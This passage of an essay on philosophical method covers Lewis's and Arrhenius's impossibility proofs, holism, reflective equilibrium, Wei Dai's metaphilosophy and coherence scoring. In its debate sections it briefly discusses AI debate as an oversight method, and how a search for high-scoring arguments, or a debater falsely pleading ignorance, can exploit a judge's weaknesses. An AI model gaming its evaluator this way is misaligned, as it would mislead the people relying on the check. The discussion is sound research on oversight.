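With the die, this would mean that the chance of a six given an even number (1/3) is the same as the chance of a six (1/6). More generally, learning A could never change the probability of B unless it settled B, so nobody could have partial evidence for anything.

A reader can check these five lines without relying on intuitions about what "if" means, and a proof assistant could check them too. Lewis gave up the thesis. Others kept it, and because the argument is so short, they could say exactly which part they rejected. Mura uses de Finetti's idea that a conditional is neither true nor false when its "if" part is false, much as a bet on a six is called off when the roll doesn't meet the agreed condition. The conditional's probability is then the fraction of rolls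 meeting the condition on which it is true, which is 1/3 for the die, and the averaging in the first line no longer works. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that Lewis relied on too strong a notion of what rationality requires, one that Lewis later abandoned in other contexts.

Another well-known response is that "if A then B" changes its meaning when the speaker's information changes, so the conditional in the second line isn't the one in the fourth. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* argues that this isn't plausible for one leading theory of "if". Lewis himself later suggested measuring the probability of a conditional in a way that takes its presuppositions for granted, which may avoid his result. Daniel Nolan wrote in 2026 that this fails for the same reasons as other accounts, and Wolfgang Schwarz replied that it is incomplete but does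 avoid the result. Fifty years after Lewis's paper, philosophers disagree about what to give up, but not about whether the five lines are valid.

### An impossibility theorem about populations

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit noticed that many natural theories lead to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations based on welfare can avoid this conclusion and also satisfy three modest-looking principles about dominance, equality and the addition of people.

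A simpler relative of this theorem appears in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Suppose that welfare comes in levels from 1 to 100, where 100 is an excellent life and the lowest few levels are barely worth living. The proof uses two principles:

- **Quantity:** for any number of people at one level, some larger number of people one level down would be at least as good.
- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is at one level and everyone in the second is below it, the first is better.

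The argument starts with a million people at level 100. By Quantity, some larger population at level 99 is at least as good, then a still larger one at level 98, and so on. After 98 steps, an enormous population at level 2 is at least as good as the original million. By Egalitarian Dominance, the same number of people at level 3 would be better still, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

The proof is easy to follow, and ethicists have drawn very different lessons from results like it. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, would stop trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because they find that rival theories such as average utilitarianism also have repugnant implications in some choices. Accepting it wouldn't answer every theorem, because Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) replaces the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with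 a weaker one. Larry Temkin has questioned the assumption that if C is better than B and B is better than A, C must be better than A.

Others hold lexical views, on which no number of mediocre lives can outweigh enough excellent ones. They deny that a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life to a very bad one. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* accepts that this denial avoids Arrhenius's theorems, but reworks the theorems for risky prospects so that they also apply to lexical views. Hyde, in *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*, wants to reject the 2000 theorem because, if it holds, the fully satisfactory theory that Parfit called Theory X cannot exist.

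### What a refutation leaves open

Each of these proofs certifies that some set of claims can't all be true. If four claims can't all be true, a consistent person's probabilities for them add up to at most 3. Someone who was 95% sure of each of Arrhenius's four conditions had a total of 3.8, so they must lower it by at least 0.8 to be consistent. The theorem doesn't determine whether they should take all of that from one condition or spread it over all four.

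Gettier's argument has the same structure. Three claims conflict: that justified true belief is always knowledge, that Smith's belief is justified, and that Smith doesn't know. Most philosophers dropped the first because they were much surer of the other two, so the argument seems to refute that thesis in particular. In population ethics, people are about equally attached to several of the principles, so an equally sound theorem leaves them divided over which to reject. How much a refutation settles therefore depends on how confident its readers already were in each claim.

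Refutations are easier because the opponent supplies most of the premises, and the view is also wrong about this. Lewis could assume the thesis he was refuting because his opponents believed it, and he needed little else beyond the rules of probability. Someone who wants to establish a thesis has to find premises that doubters already accept, and philosophy has few of those. The "for every" form of a claim is not the obstacle, since Lewis's result covers every possible meaning of "if" that fits his assumptions, Arrhenius's covers every possible ranking of populations by welfare, and both have short proofs.

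Some positive claims also have short certificates. Gettier's story supports the claim that someone can have a justified true belief without knowledge, and a model with one world proves that Scott's version of Gödel's axioms is consistent. These are claims that something is possible, so a single example is enough. Refutations could also prove a general thesis if someone had a complete list of its rivals, just as ruling out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors of 97 proves that 97 is prime. Epistemologists have rejected dozens of definitions of knowledge since 1963, but nobody has a list of every possible definition.

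## The view that justification belongs to whole systems of belief

Arrhenius proved that his conditions on population ethics conflict, but his readers still had to decide which one to drop. Holists doubt that a short certificate could settle a decision like that. They think a claim is justified by its place in a whole system of beliefs, and the certificate would leave out nearly all of that system.

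A dispute about justice gives a simple case. Imagine a society of ten people that can choose between two sets of institutions. Under the equal arrangement, everyone has 10 units of satisfaction, which makes 100 in total. Under the unequal arrangement, nine people have 12 units and the tenth has 1, which makes 109. Classical utilitarians judge institutions by the total satisfaction they produce, so they prefer the unequal arrangement. The American philosopher John Rawls disagreed with them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), a revision of his 1971 book, he argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, and the worst-off in particular. (Rawls counted goods such as income, not satisfaction, but the numbers can stand for either.)

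Two premises entail that the unequal arrangement is unjust: inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, and this one leaves the worst-off person with 1 unit instead of 10. Any verifier could check that derivation, but utilitarians reject the first premise and can derive the opposite conclusion just as quickly from their own premises.

### Quine on testing beliefs together

W. V. Quine gave holism its best-known formulation in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that statements about the external world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He was rejecting one of the two dogmas, that each statement about the world has its own range of possible experiences that would count for it and another that would count against it, which would let people test any statement by itself.

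He drew this lesson from Rudolf Carnap's attempt to translate statements about physical objects, one at a time, into statements about immediate experience. Carnap had no translation for the statement that a certain quality, such as a colour, is at a certain point in space and time. Instead, he gave instructions for assigning qualities to points so that the whole picture was as simple as experience allowed, and for revising the assignments as more experience came in. Whether the colour is at that point therefore depends on all the other assignments.

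Quine pictured human knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with it, people have to change something, but they can choose what. Suppose someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, walks down it and sees none. She could drop the belief or decide she was hallucinating. Quine thought people could hold on to any statement if they changed enough others. He also thought no statement was safe from revision, and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up a law of logic.

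Holism makes the starting points of a derivation look less special. Quine wrote that asking which truths are really postulates is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points. Someone using a proof assistant has to choose some axioms, but on Quine's view choosing them doesn't make them any more secure than the theorems.

### Rawls, Goodman and Daniels on reflective equilibrium

Quine's essay is about science and logic. Philosophers who applied similar ideas to ethics could also draw on Nelson Goodman's 1955 account of how people justify rules of inference. Goodman wrote that people change a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. He admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

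Rawls used the same kind of mutual adjustment for principles of justice. He begins with a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or what they will want from life. Anyone who might turn out to be the tenth person has a reason to choose a principle that favours the equal arrangement. But someone with an equal chance of being each of the ten could expect 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.9 units from the unequal arrangement, and might prefer that gamble to a certain 10. Rawls could have added a rule against gambling, but he thought this would make the method fruitless, because he and some utilitarians disagree about whether people should take such chances.

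So Rawls also starts from judgements he is confident about, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If people in the original position would choose principles that agree with these judgements, this supports his description of the original position. If the principles conflict with a judgement, he can change the description or give up the judgement. He keeps revising one or the other until they fit, and calls the result reflective equilibrium. A new case or argument could still upset it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, even the judgements that Rawls calls fixed points remain open to revision, so his followers don't have to show that some special set of beliefs is justified directly.

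Rawls contrasts this with what he calls a Cartesian justification, which deduces everything from self-evident principles. He doubts that any moral principles can fill that role. He writes that "mere proof is not justification", because a proof only shows how propositions are logically related. It becomes a justification when both parties accept its starting points, or when they find its conclusions so compelling that they come to accept the starting points. Rawls says his own theory is justified by the mutual support of many considerations, which is closer to Charles Peirce's image of a cable of many slender fibres than to a chain.

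People's beliefs could agree in this way and still be badly wrong. The nine people who gain from the unequal arrangement might sincerely judge it fair and find a principle that fits. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (Daniels, 1996), Norman Daniels argues that simple coherence is not enough, since moral judgements may only reflect someone's class, self-interest or historical accident. His version also includes background theories, such as theories of what persons are and what role morality has in society. He wanted these theories to have some support independent of those moral judgements, so that they could expose a bias like that of the nine.

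In 1971, Rawls wanted people seeking reflective equilibrium to consider every description that their judgements might plausibly fit, with "all relevant philosophical arguments for them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, but nobody can have carried out Rawls's full version, because philosophers are still inventing new descriptions and arguments.

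### Lewis on prices and Fodor on belief

David Lewis thought that refutations in philosophy are seldom conclusive, although his own proof about conditionals is one of the clearest. In the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), he wrote that intuitions and theories are both just opinions, and that a reasonable aim is to bring them into equilibrium. He thought that a theory usually survives its refutation "at a price", and that philosophers measure this price by arguing. He allowed that Gödel and Gettier may have refuted theories conclusively. Lewis himself held a view that is famously hard to believe, that other possible worlds are as real as this one. He argued that it was worth accepting because it simplified theories of necessity, conditionals and much else.

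In the ten-person society, utilitarians have to accept what happens to the tenth person. Rawls has to accept unwelcome results in other cases. If nine people could have 100 units each while the tenth had 9, his principle would still favour 10 for everyone. He replied that he did not mean the principle for abstract possibilities like this, which he thought would not arise under just institutions. His reply makes the result easier to accept, but it depends on a further belief about how institutions work.

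A verifier could check a list of such drawbacks one at a time, but adding them up is harder because there is no agreed unit. Lewis expected that even after philosophers had found all the arguments and counterexamples, they might still disagree about which drawbacks were acceptable, and would have no further arguments to settle it.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that all belief formation was global in something like this way. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985), he contrasts thinking with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who know they are equal. Fodor concluded that visual perception relies on a limited store of information that leaves out some of what the person knows. He held that thinking is "global rather than local" and draws on information from very different subjects.

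Fodor's 1983 book, *The Modularity of Mind*, makes two separate points about how people settle on beliefs. One is that anything a person knows may bear on anything else. Botany could constrain astronomy, if someone found the connection. The other is that how well a belief is supported depends on properties of the whole belief system, because a theory's simplicity and plausibility depend on what else one believes. A verifier with a fixed local check would resemble the visual system as Fodor describes it. It would be fast, but it would miss anything outside its own store of information. Fodor could not explain how people do better, and he called higher thought and scientific discovery "deeply mysterious".

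### Four claims that go by the name of holism

These writers make at least four different claims, and each one threatens something different about certificates.

If support is a property of the whole system, local checks may not be enough to establish it. Neither Rawls's principle nor the judgement about the tenth person is enough to show how well his theory organises everything else he believes. But some properties of a whole are easy to check in parts. The answers in a finished crossword have to fit together as a whole, and a reader can confirm that they do by checking one crossing at a time. Whether systems of belief can be checked this way depends on what "fitting together" means, which is a question for formal models of coherence and reflective equilibrium.

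The claim that any belief may turn out to be relevant threatens soundness. If a conclusion follows from some premises, adding another premise can't stop it from following. Support of the kind Fodor describes is less stable, because a new consideration can remove it. Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they let one person's gain make up for another's loss. Derek Parfit answered with a theory of personal identity. He argued that if the facts that make someone the same person over time are less deep than people think, the boundaries between people may matter less too, and so may the difference between the tenth person and the other nine. A certificate written before Parfit's work would probably have left out personal identity, and no rule fixed in advance would have shown that something was missing. But once someone has found such a connection, it may take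 only a page to state.

Rawls relies most openly on comparison with rival theories, which could make a certificate for his theory long. To show that his theory is the best one, he would have to compare it with every alternative, but he compares it with only a few leading traditions, including utilitarianism. He accepts that a fuller list would make the argument stronger, and even doubts that his principles would be ranked first on anything like a complete list. He concludes only that a fully adequate theory, if there is one, will look more like his than like the others he discusses. He also assumes that, with a limit on how complex a theory may be, there are in effect finitely many reasonable alternatives. Finiteness alone doesn't make the comparison feasible, because a finite list can still be too long to work through, as a list of every possible group of 300 Facebook users would be.

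The remaining claim, that the meaning of a step depends on its context, casts doubt on whether an outsider could do the checking. Suppose someone argues that the unequal arrangement is unjust because it fails to respect the tenth person. Everyone could agree that people should be respected, but utilitarians can say that they respect people by counting everyone's satisfaction equally. Rawls refuses to derive his principles from respect for persons, because he thinks the notion has no definite content until a theory of justice supplies it. An author could add a definition to the certificate, as people who formalise arguments do, but Rawls objects that definitions then become the main part of the doctrine and so need justifying as well.

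Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine called the whole of science "the unit of empirical significance", which is a claim about meaning as well as evidence. Fodor agreed with him that evidential support is global, but argued for years against holism about meaning. If the meaning of a word depended on everything a person believes, Rawls and a utilitarian would never mean quite the same thing by "unjust", and it would be hard to explain how they could disagree about the tenth person.

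Open-ended relevance and the need to compare theories seem to be more serious problems for certificates than ambiguous words or global properties. An author can often clarify a word well enough for a particular dispute, and a global property may still have a local check. It is much harder to show that nobody will find another relevant consideration or a better theory.

### Whether science is any different

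Quine thought that giving up the two dogmas would blur the supposed boundary between speculative metaphysics and natural science. In *Armchair Philosophy*, Williamson (2019) argues that philosophy resembles other sciences, mainly by comparing it with mathematics. Mathematicians prove theorems from first principles, but they can't prove the first principles in the same way. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that people believe these principles because they can see that the consequences are true. Williamson calls this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Philosophers can use it, as Lewis did, by looking for a few simple, informative principles that explain many apparently unrelated facts.

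Williamson doesn't expect simple laws without exceptions in areas such as ethics and the theory of knowledge, because the human world is too messy. Biologists have the same problem and often respond by studying simplified models. For example, to understand why species tend to have two sexes and not three, a biologist could write down reasonable rules for reproduction with three sexes and work out what would go wrong. Williamson thinks that much progress in philosophy also consists in building better models. This would make short refutations less powerful, since a model doesn't have to fit every case to be useful. A certificate would have to show that one model is better than another, which takes more than one counterexample.

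If philosophy and science use such similar methods, holism alone can't rule out easy checks, because science is holistic too. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued for holism in science in 1906, decades before Quine. In one of his examples, Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found in 1850 that it travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on other assumptions, so a defender of the particle theory could have kept it by changing one of those. The result didn't prove that light is a wave either, since physicists could never be sure that they had thought of every possibility. He compared a physicist repairing a theory to a doctor, who has to treat the patient as a whole and can't take him apart as a watchmaker would a watch.

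Yet many scientific claims are easy to check. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around 1758. Astronomers spent months calculating the details, but Johann Palitzsch, a Saxon farmer and amateur astronomer, found the comet with a telescope on Christmas night in 1758. His observation was an easy check on Halley's prediction, although it did not prove Newton's theory of gravity, on which the prediction was based. People with different theories of gravity could accept the observation because they agreed about telescopes and about what a comet looks like. Quine's view allows for such checks. He thought people prefer to disturb their system of beliefs as little as possible, so if they see no brick houses on Elm Street, they usually just drop the belief that there are some.

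Some checks in philosophy work in the same way. Gettier's readers accepted his story because they agreed about nearly everything in it, and a theory that allowed racial discrimination would quickly be rejected because it conflicts with one of Rawls's fixed points. The example of the ten-person society is harder to settle. Rawls writes that people have much less assurance about the right distribution of wealth than about discrimination, and utilitarians can deny that the unequal arrangement is unjust without seeming to have missed something obvious. Quine was pessimistic about ethics in general, and later called it methodologically infirm compared with science because it has nothing like observation to test its claims against.

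Wei Dai sees a larger difference. In the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he objected to Williamson that philosophy has no counterpart to logic and set theory. He adds that it has none to the formal model of science either. That model is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction from the 1960s. It uses every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The theory predicts what will come next by combining the programs' outputs according to their weights.

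This procedure is holistic, since it compares every possible theory against all the evidence. The comparison is definite but hard to carry out. Anyone can confirm that a fast program reproduces the observations, but there is no general method for confirming that no shorter program does. Wei Dai grants that the formal models of science and mathematics are "very far from perfect".

It isn't obvious what a comparable model of philosophy would look like. Solomonoff induction compares theories against fixed observations, but in reflective equilibrium people may also revise the judgements that a theory is supposed to fit. A utilitarian who at first finds the unequal arrangement unjust can keep the theory and give up the judgement. That may be a reasonable correction or only a way of protecting the theory, and nobody has a formula for telling which.

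Williamson can point to formal successes, such as philosophers' good models of what people know about one another's knowledge. Economists and computer scientists also use these models, which are far better than anything available in 1950. But these successes are models of particular subjects, such as knowledge and meaning, while Wei Dai is asking for a model of philosophical reasoning itself.

Part of the contrast may come from how people use the word "philosophy". Another commenter on the same post describes it as the pursuit of truth where all known methods fail. On that definition, a question stops being philosophical as soon as someone finds a reliable way to answer it. Palitzsch also found Halley's comet two centuries before Solomonoff induction existed, which is a problem for Wei Dai's explanation. Astronomers could check predictions without a formal model of science, as long as they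 agreed about what they would see if a prediction was right. Rawls and the utilitarians don't agree about what would show that the tenth person's treatment is unjust.

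## The view that philosophy is a debate with no fixed number of rounds

Wei Dai compared philosophy with mathematics in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), seven years before he objected to Williamson's view. In mathematics, he wrote, people can settle any debate by producing a proof, so mathematics resembles NP, though in practice finding and fixing flaws in the proof may take a couple more rounds. Philosophers propose ideas, object to them, answer the objections and then object to the answers. Dai suggested that no fixed number of rounds may be enough to settle all philosophical problems.

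Dai reached this view by considering how general philosophy is. People turn to it when they have no established method for answering a question, and it seems to make very slow progress on questions of almost any kind. A method that can solve every problem in a large class has to be powerful enough for the hardest of them. If philosophy is such a method, it must have what Dai calls a "high computational complexity class", whether measured by computing time, by how long a group of people would need, or by rounds of debate. Its slowness would then be unsurprising. Dai says only that we don't seem to have a reason to think philosophy isn't fully general. One commenter on his essay thinks we do, arguing that philosophers are good at separating out part of a big question for some other science to work on, but bad at finding answers.

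"No fixed number of rounds" could mean several things. If chessboards could be any size, no single number of moves would cover every forced mate, but each forced mate would have its own number. If philosophy is like that, every question gets settled eventually. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, longer questions may need more rounds, but the limit is a polynomial in the length of the question, so everyone knows in advance when a debate must end. Dai also makes a stronger comparison, to a machine that always reaches the right answer but never indicates that it has. Some questions might also never get settled.

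Even for formal debates, nobody has proved that more rounds settle more questions. A proof that every extra round helps would also prove that P ≠ NP.

### Yudkowsky's four layers

Dai later wrote that he thinks he was influenced by the paper by Irving and colleagues and by Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Four Layers of Intellectual Conversation". Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, posted the piece on Facebook in December 2016. His four layers are a thesis, a critique, a response and a counter-response. He argued that people are careless when they expect nobody to point out their mistakes. This applies to critics too, so a critique is worth little unless the critic expects a response, and the response is worth little unless its author expects a counter-response.

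A dispute in psychology had all four layers. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after solving a puzzle with words related to old age. Sixteen years later, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues found no such effect when the experimenter didn't know what to expect, but found one when the experimenter expected it. Bargh replied that his own experimenter hadn't known what to expect either, and that the new study had used too many words about old age. Members of Doyen's team and others answered that a robust effect wouldn't depend on such small changes.

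By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a counter-response also needs someone to answer it, and so on without end, but his essay doesn't explain why four layers should be enough. One suggestion is that people can't think many replies ahead, so someone who expects three more layers behaves as if the replies might go on forever. If that's right, a small fixed number of rounds may be all people need to keep one another careful. But Yudkowsky's argument is about incentives, while the complexity results are about which questions a limited judge can decide, so four layers could be enough to make everyone careful and still be too few to settle the question.

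### A machine that can change its answer

Dai's stronger comparison is with the general Turing machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber defined in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. Normally it solves a problem by giving an answer and stopping. A general Turing machine may run forever and edit what it has already written. In Dai's description, it solves a problem if it edits its output only finitely many times and the final version is correct.

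A conjecture that Leonhard Euler made in 1769 implies that no four fifth powers add up to another fifth power. A machine could display "there are none" and then try every combination of positive whole numbers in order of size. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. When the machine reached these numbers, it would change its display to "there are some" and never change it again. Until then the display would have been wrong, and no one could have told this by looking at it.

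If the machine instead looked for two cubes that add up to a cube, it would display "there are none" forever. People can be sure that the display will never change, because mathematicians have proved that no such cubes exist. But a proof doesn't always exist. Schmidhuber describes a machine that prints 0, runs some other program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if that program stops. Its final answer is correct for every program. Suppose every program that runs forever had a finite certificate of this that a computer could check. Then someone could decide whether any given program stops by running it while going through all possible certificates, until either the program stopped or a valid certificate turned up. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program. So for some programs the 0 is final, but no such certificate exists.

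This machine changes its answer at most once. A limit on the number of revisions therefore does not help unless there is also a limit on when they can happen. Even if philosophers knew that at most one more objection to a theory would succeed, they might have no way to certify that nobody would raise it.

Philosophers' situation may be worse than this, since they don't know that their answers will ever settle. Schmidhuber proved that no general Turing machine can reliably predict whether another one's output will settle, even if it can keep revising its prediction. If there were such a predictor, we could build a contrary machine that takes any program and tracks the prediction for that program run on a copy of itself. While the prediction is "it will settle", the contrary machine keeps changing its output, and while the prediction is "it won't", it leaves its output alone. Suppose we run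 the contrary machine on a copy of itself. If the predictor ends up with "it will settle", the output changes forever, and if it ends up with "it won't", the output settles, so the predictor is wrong either way.

Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this, because people keep changing their minds in response to new arguments and never really know when they have reached a correct answer. The comparison assumes that a correct answer exists, a subject that came up again in 2025 in an exchange between Dai and debate researchers. It also doesn't show that any particular philosophical answer lacks a certificate. Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove that many individual programs run forever, as they did for the one that looks for cubes.

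### Proposing, evaluating and learning

Dai wrote the essay because he was worried about what a powerful AI might do if it were guided by wrong philosophical ideas. One remedy would be to train AI systems to reason about philosophy as people do. To explain why he thought this would be difficult, he divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- People propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and some are much likelier to occur to them than others.
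- They evaluate the ideas and arguments they already have.
- What they have considered so far changes a hidden state, which affects how they do the other two.

A verifier does only the second part. Dai worries that nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to be confident about leaving out the other two. He allows that it might still work out well if a computer with a good copy of human evaluation searched for the arguments that score highest.

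One problem is that a search finds an evaluator's mistakes as well as good arguments. Suppose a computer generates a million arguments, of which 100 are good. The evaluator recognises all the good ones and wrongly approves only one in a thousand of the bad ones. It still approves about 1,000 bad arguments, ten for every good one. People don't usually face this problem on such a scale, because they think of far fewer arguments and don't generate them by searching for whatever scores well. Dai mentions that designers could guard against arguments that exploit an evaluator's weaknesses, but he doesn't think this would make it safe to leave out the rest.

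The hidden state is a problem for any fixed evaluator. A copy of a typical philosopher's judgement in 1960 would probably have approved of defining knowledge as justified true belief. If shown Gettier's story, it might have seen that Smith's justified true belief isn't knowledge. But people who read Gettier also learned to look for cases where a belief is true by luck, and they became suspicious of definitions they had not yet tested in this way. A copy that can't learn would judge the next definition as if it had never read Gettier. Training a system to learn as philosophers do is harder, because nobody can observe what changes in their minds and there are few records of people proposing new philosophical ideas.

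A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against one another and against human reasoning excluded from their training. Dai replied that this could miss entire classes of philosophical problems, because people can't test a model on problems they don't yet know exist. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable but is more hopeful that AI could do philosophy well.

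### Other reasons for endless discussion

A high complexity class would explain a long philosophical discussion, but there are other possible explanations. Another commenter on Dai's essay called philosophy "weakly verifiable argumentation". Mathematicians can break a proof into steps that are each quick to check. Philosophers haven't agreed on a set of basic steps, so someone may always find a reason to reject a step, and someone else may then find a reason to reject that reason. The commenter adds that many philosophical questions are not yet clearly defined. On this account, philosophy might turn into mathematics if people found the right axioms, or it might never do so.

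When a question is vague, defining its terms should end the dispute. People can argue for a long time about whether a ship is still the same ship after the crew has replaced every plank. If they all agree that none of the original wood remains and that the ship stayed in service throughout, they may disagree only about the word "same". But if they still disagree about who owns the ship, the dispute was about more than that word.

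A debate may also stay open because facts are missing. In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight alone after gaining sight. Philosophers argued about this for more than three centuries. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues reported tests on five young people in India who had gained their sight through surgery. Soon after the operation, they did little better than chance at recognising by sight an object they had just felt. Some philosophers replied that the patients might not yet have seen the shapes clearly enough for a fair test. Better experiments could settle that in a way that more rounds of argument probably couldn't.

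People's standards may also change while they argue. One test is to show a judge the same exchange again a year later. If the verdict has changed although nobody has added an argument, something other than the exchange changed it. However, Dai's model implies that good philosophers will sometimes fail this test, because what they learn in the meantime should affect how they evaluate arguments. The test can detect a change of standards but can't show whether the new standards are better.

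Irving and colleagues suggest a more direct method of asking judges for their opinion after each statement in a debate. They would regard a debate as a failure if each new statement still changed the judge's mind at the end. Records of these opinions could also help to separate the explanations. If judges with similar standards keep changing their minds together, the later arguments are probably influencing them. If each judge settles early but on opposite sides, more rounds are unlikely to help. Still, no finite record could show that a question will never be settled, since the judges might all agree after one more round.

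There may also be no correct way to do philosophy. Dai wrote in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) that he wasn't making much progress in understanding philosophy by himself. A commenter replied that people may just be making things up based on their background and environment, and that there may be no more a "right way" to do philosophy than there are right preferences. The commenter also thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Dai answered that the first point was definitely a possibility and that he wished more people were studying it.

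Even if Dai is right about philosophy's complexity, we could infer little about any single question, since only infinite families of questions have a complexity class. Philosophy has no class in the strict sense, because nobody has specified which questions belong to the family, how to write them down and what the correct answers are. Even if someone did, the class would depend on the hardest questions, and others could be easy. Deciding who wins at chess becomes very hard for computers as the board gets larger, but many mates in two on an ordinary board take a few seconds to find. Similarly, philosophy could have a very high class and still include many questions with short certificates.

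Philosophy may also look harder than it once was. Dai points out that people have used philosophy to find faster methods for answering whole groups of questions, such as the scientific method, and that those questions then stopped counting as philosophy.

### Rewarding a debater who admits ignorance

A debate can be useful without settling every question, provided it can end in an honest "we don't know". Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In their holiday example, Alice could claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

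They explain how this could work with a game that may last longer than the debate. Suppose the debate allows 100 moves, and Alice says this isn't enough to decide who wins the game. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Her claim of ignorance stands unless Bob wins within 100 moves. It isn't enough for Alice to point out that a game could go on for a long time. In Go, for instance, people have constructed artificial games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games very rarely last more than 400, so the extremely long ones don't usually matter.

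Debaters can therefore use 100 rounds to argue about whether 100 rounds are enough. The result depends on how well Bob plays, since a weak player might fail to win a game that a stronger one could have finished. The result doesn't show that 200 rounds would be too few, or that nobody will ever settle the question.

Irving and colleagues warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. People would notice if debaters admitted ignorance all the time, but they might not notice if one debater did so on a question that has an answer and the other couldn't show that this was wrong.

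Philosophy has many arguments for ignorance. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who lived around 200 CE, recorded one that works against almost any claim. Whoever makes the claim must support it with another, then support that one, and so on forever, unless they argue in a circle or assume something without support. Alice could use this argument against Bob whether they were debating free will or how long it takes to get a passport. A judge could keep debates useful by rejecting any argument for ignorance that works equally well on the passport question, but then a sceptic could never win a debate, even if scepticism is true.

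## Whether a property of a whole system can be checked piece by piece

Holists usually answer Sextus by accepting something like circular reasoning, because they think the claims in a good system support one another. If a verifier can check that support piece by piece, as with a crossword, holism is no obstacle to certificates. To find out whether a verifier can, we need an exact account of what it means for beliefs to fit together.

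### Giving a view a score

The philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt proposed an account of coherence in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997). They start with a set of claims and weighted constraints between pairs of them. Two claims agree if, for example, one explains or entails the other. Someone satisfies an agreement constraint by accepting both claims or rejecting both, and a conflict constraint by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent view is the division into accepted and rejected claims for which the satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight. Thagard and Verbeurgt intended this account to cover many kinds of reasoning, including the adjustment of moral principles that Rawls described.

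Two famous cases in ethics show how it works. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Many people think that diverting is right and pushing is wrong. An ethicist might consider two principles and these two judgements:

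- P1: One should save as many lives as possible.
- P2: One should never use a person as a means.
- J1: Diverting the trolley is right.
- J2: Pushing the man is wrong.

The weights in the table are invented. P2 agrees only weakly with J1, because it permits diverting the trolley but gives no reason to do so. The last two constraints give each judgement some support of its own.

| Constraint | Weight | Reject only P1 | Accept only P1 and J1 |
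|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and J1 agree | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| P1 and J2 conflict | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P2 and J2 agree | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| P2 and J1 agree | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P1 and P2 conflict | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accept J1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accept J2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 16 | 15 |

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide four claims into accepted and rejected, and none of them meets every constraint. The best is to reject only P1, which scores 16. If someone becomes less sure that pushing is wrong, and the weight for accepting J2 falls from 3 to 1, rejecting only P1 scores 14. Accepting only P1 and J1 still scores 15, so the best view is now that pushing isn't wrong.

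Without the last two constraints, every view would score the same as its exact opposite, because swapping the accepted and rejected claims doesn't change which claims are grouped together. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore favour some claims, such as reports of observations, without guaranteeing that they will be accepted. They argue that this connects coherence with truth, since the world partly causes what people observe. They admit that the connection is harder to make in ethics.

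### Checking a score and looking for a better one

The list of accepted claims is a short certificate for the statement "This view scores 16." A verifier checks the one or two claims in each row of the table and adds up the weights. A list of 1,000 claims has at most 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check in a moment. The score is a property of the whole view, but a verifier can confirm it by looking at no more than two claims at a time.

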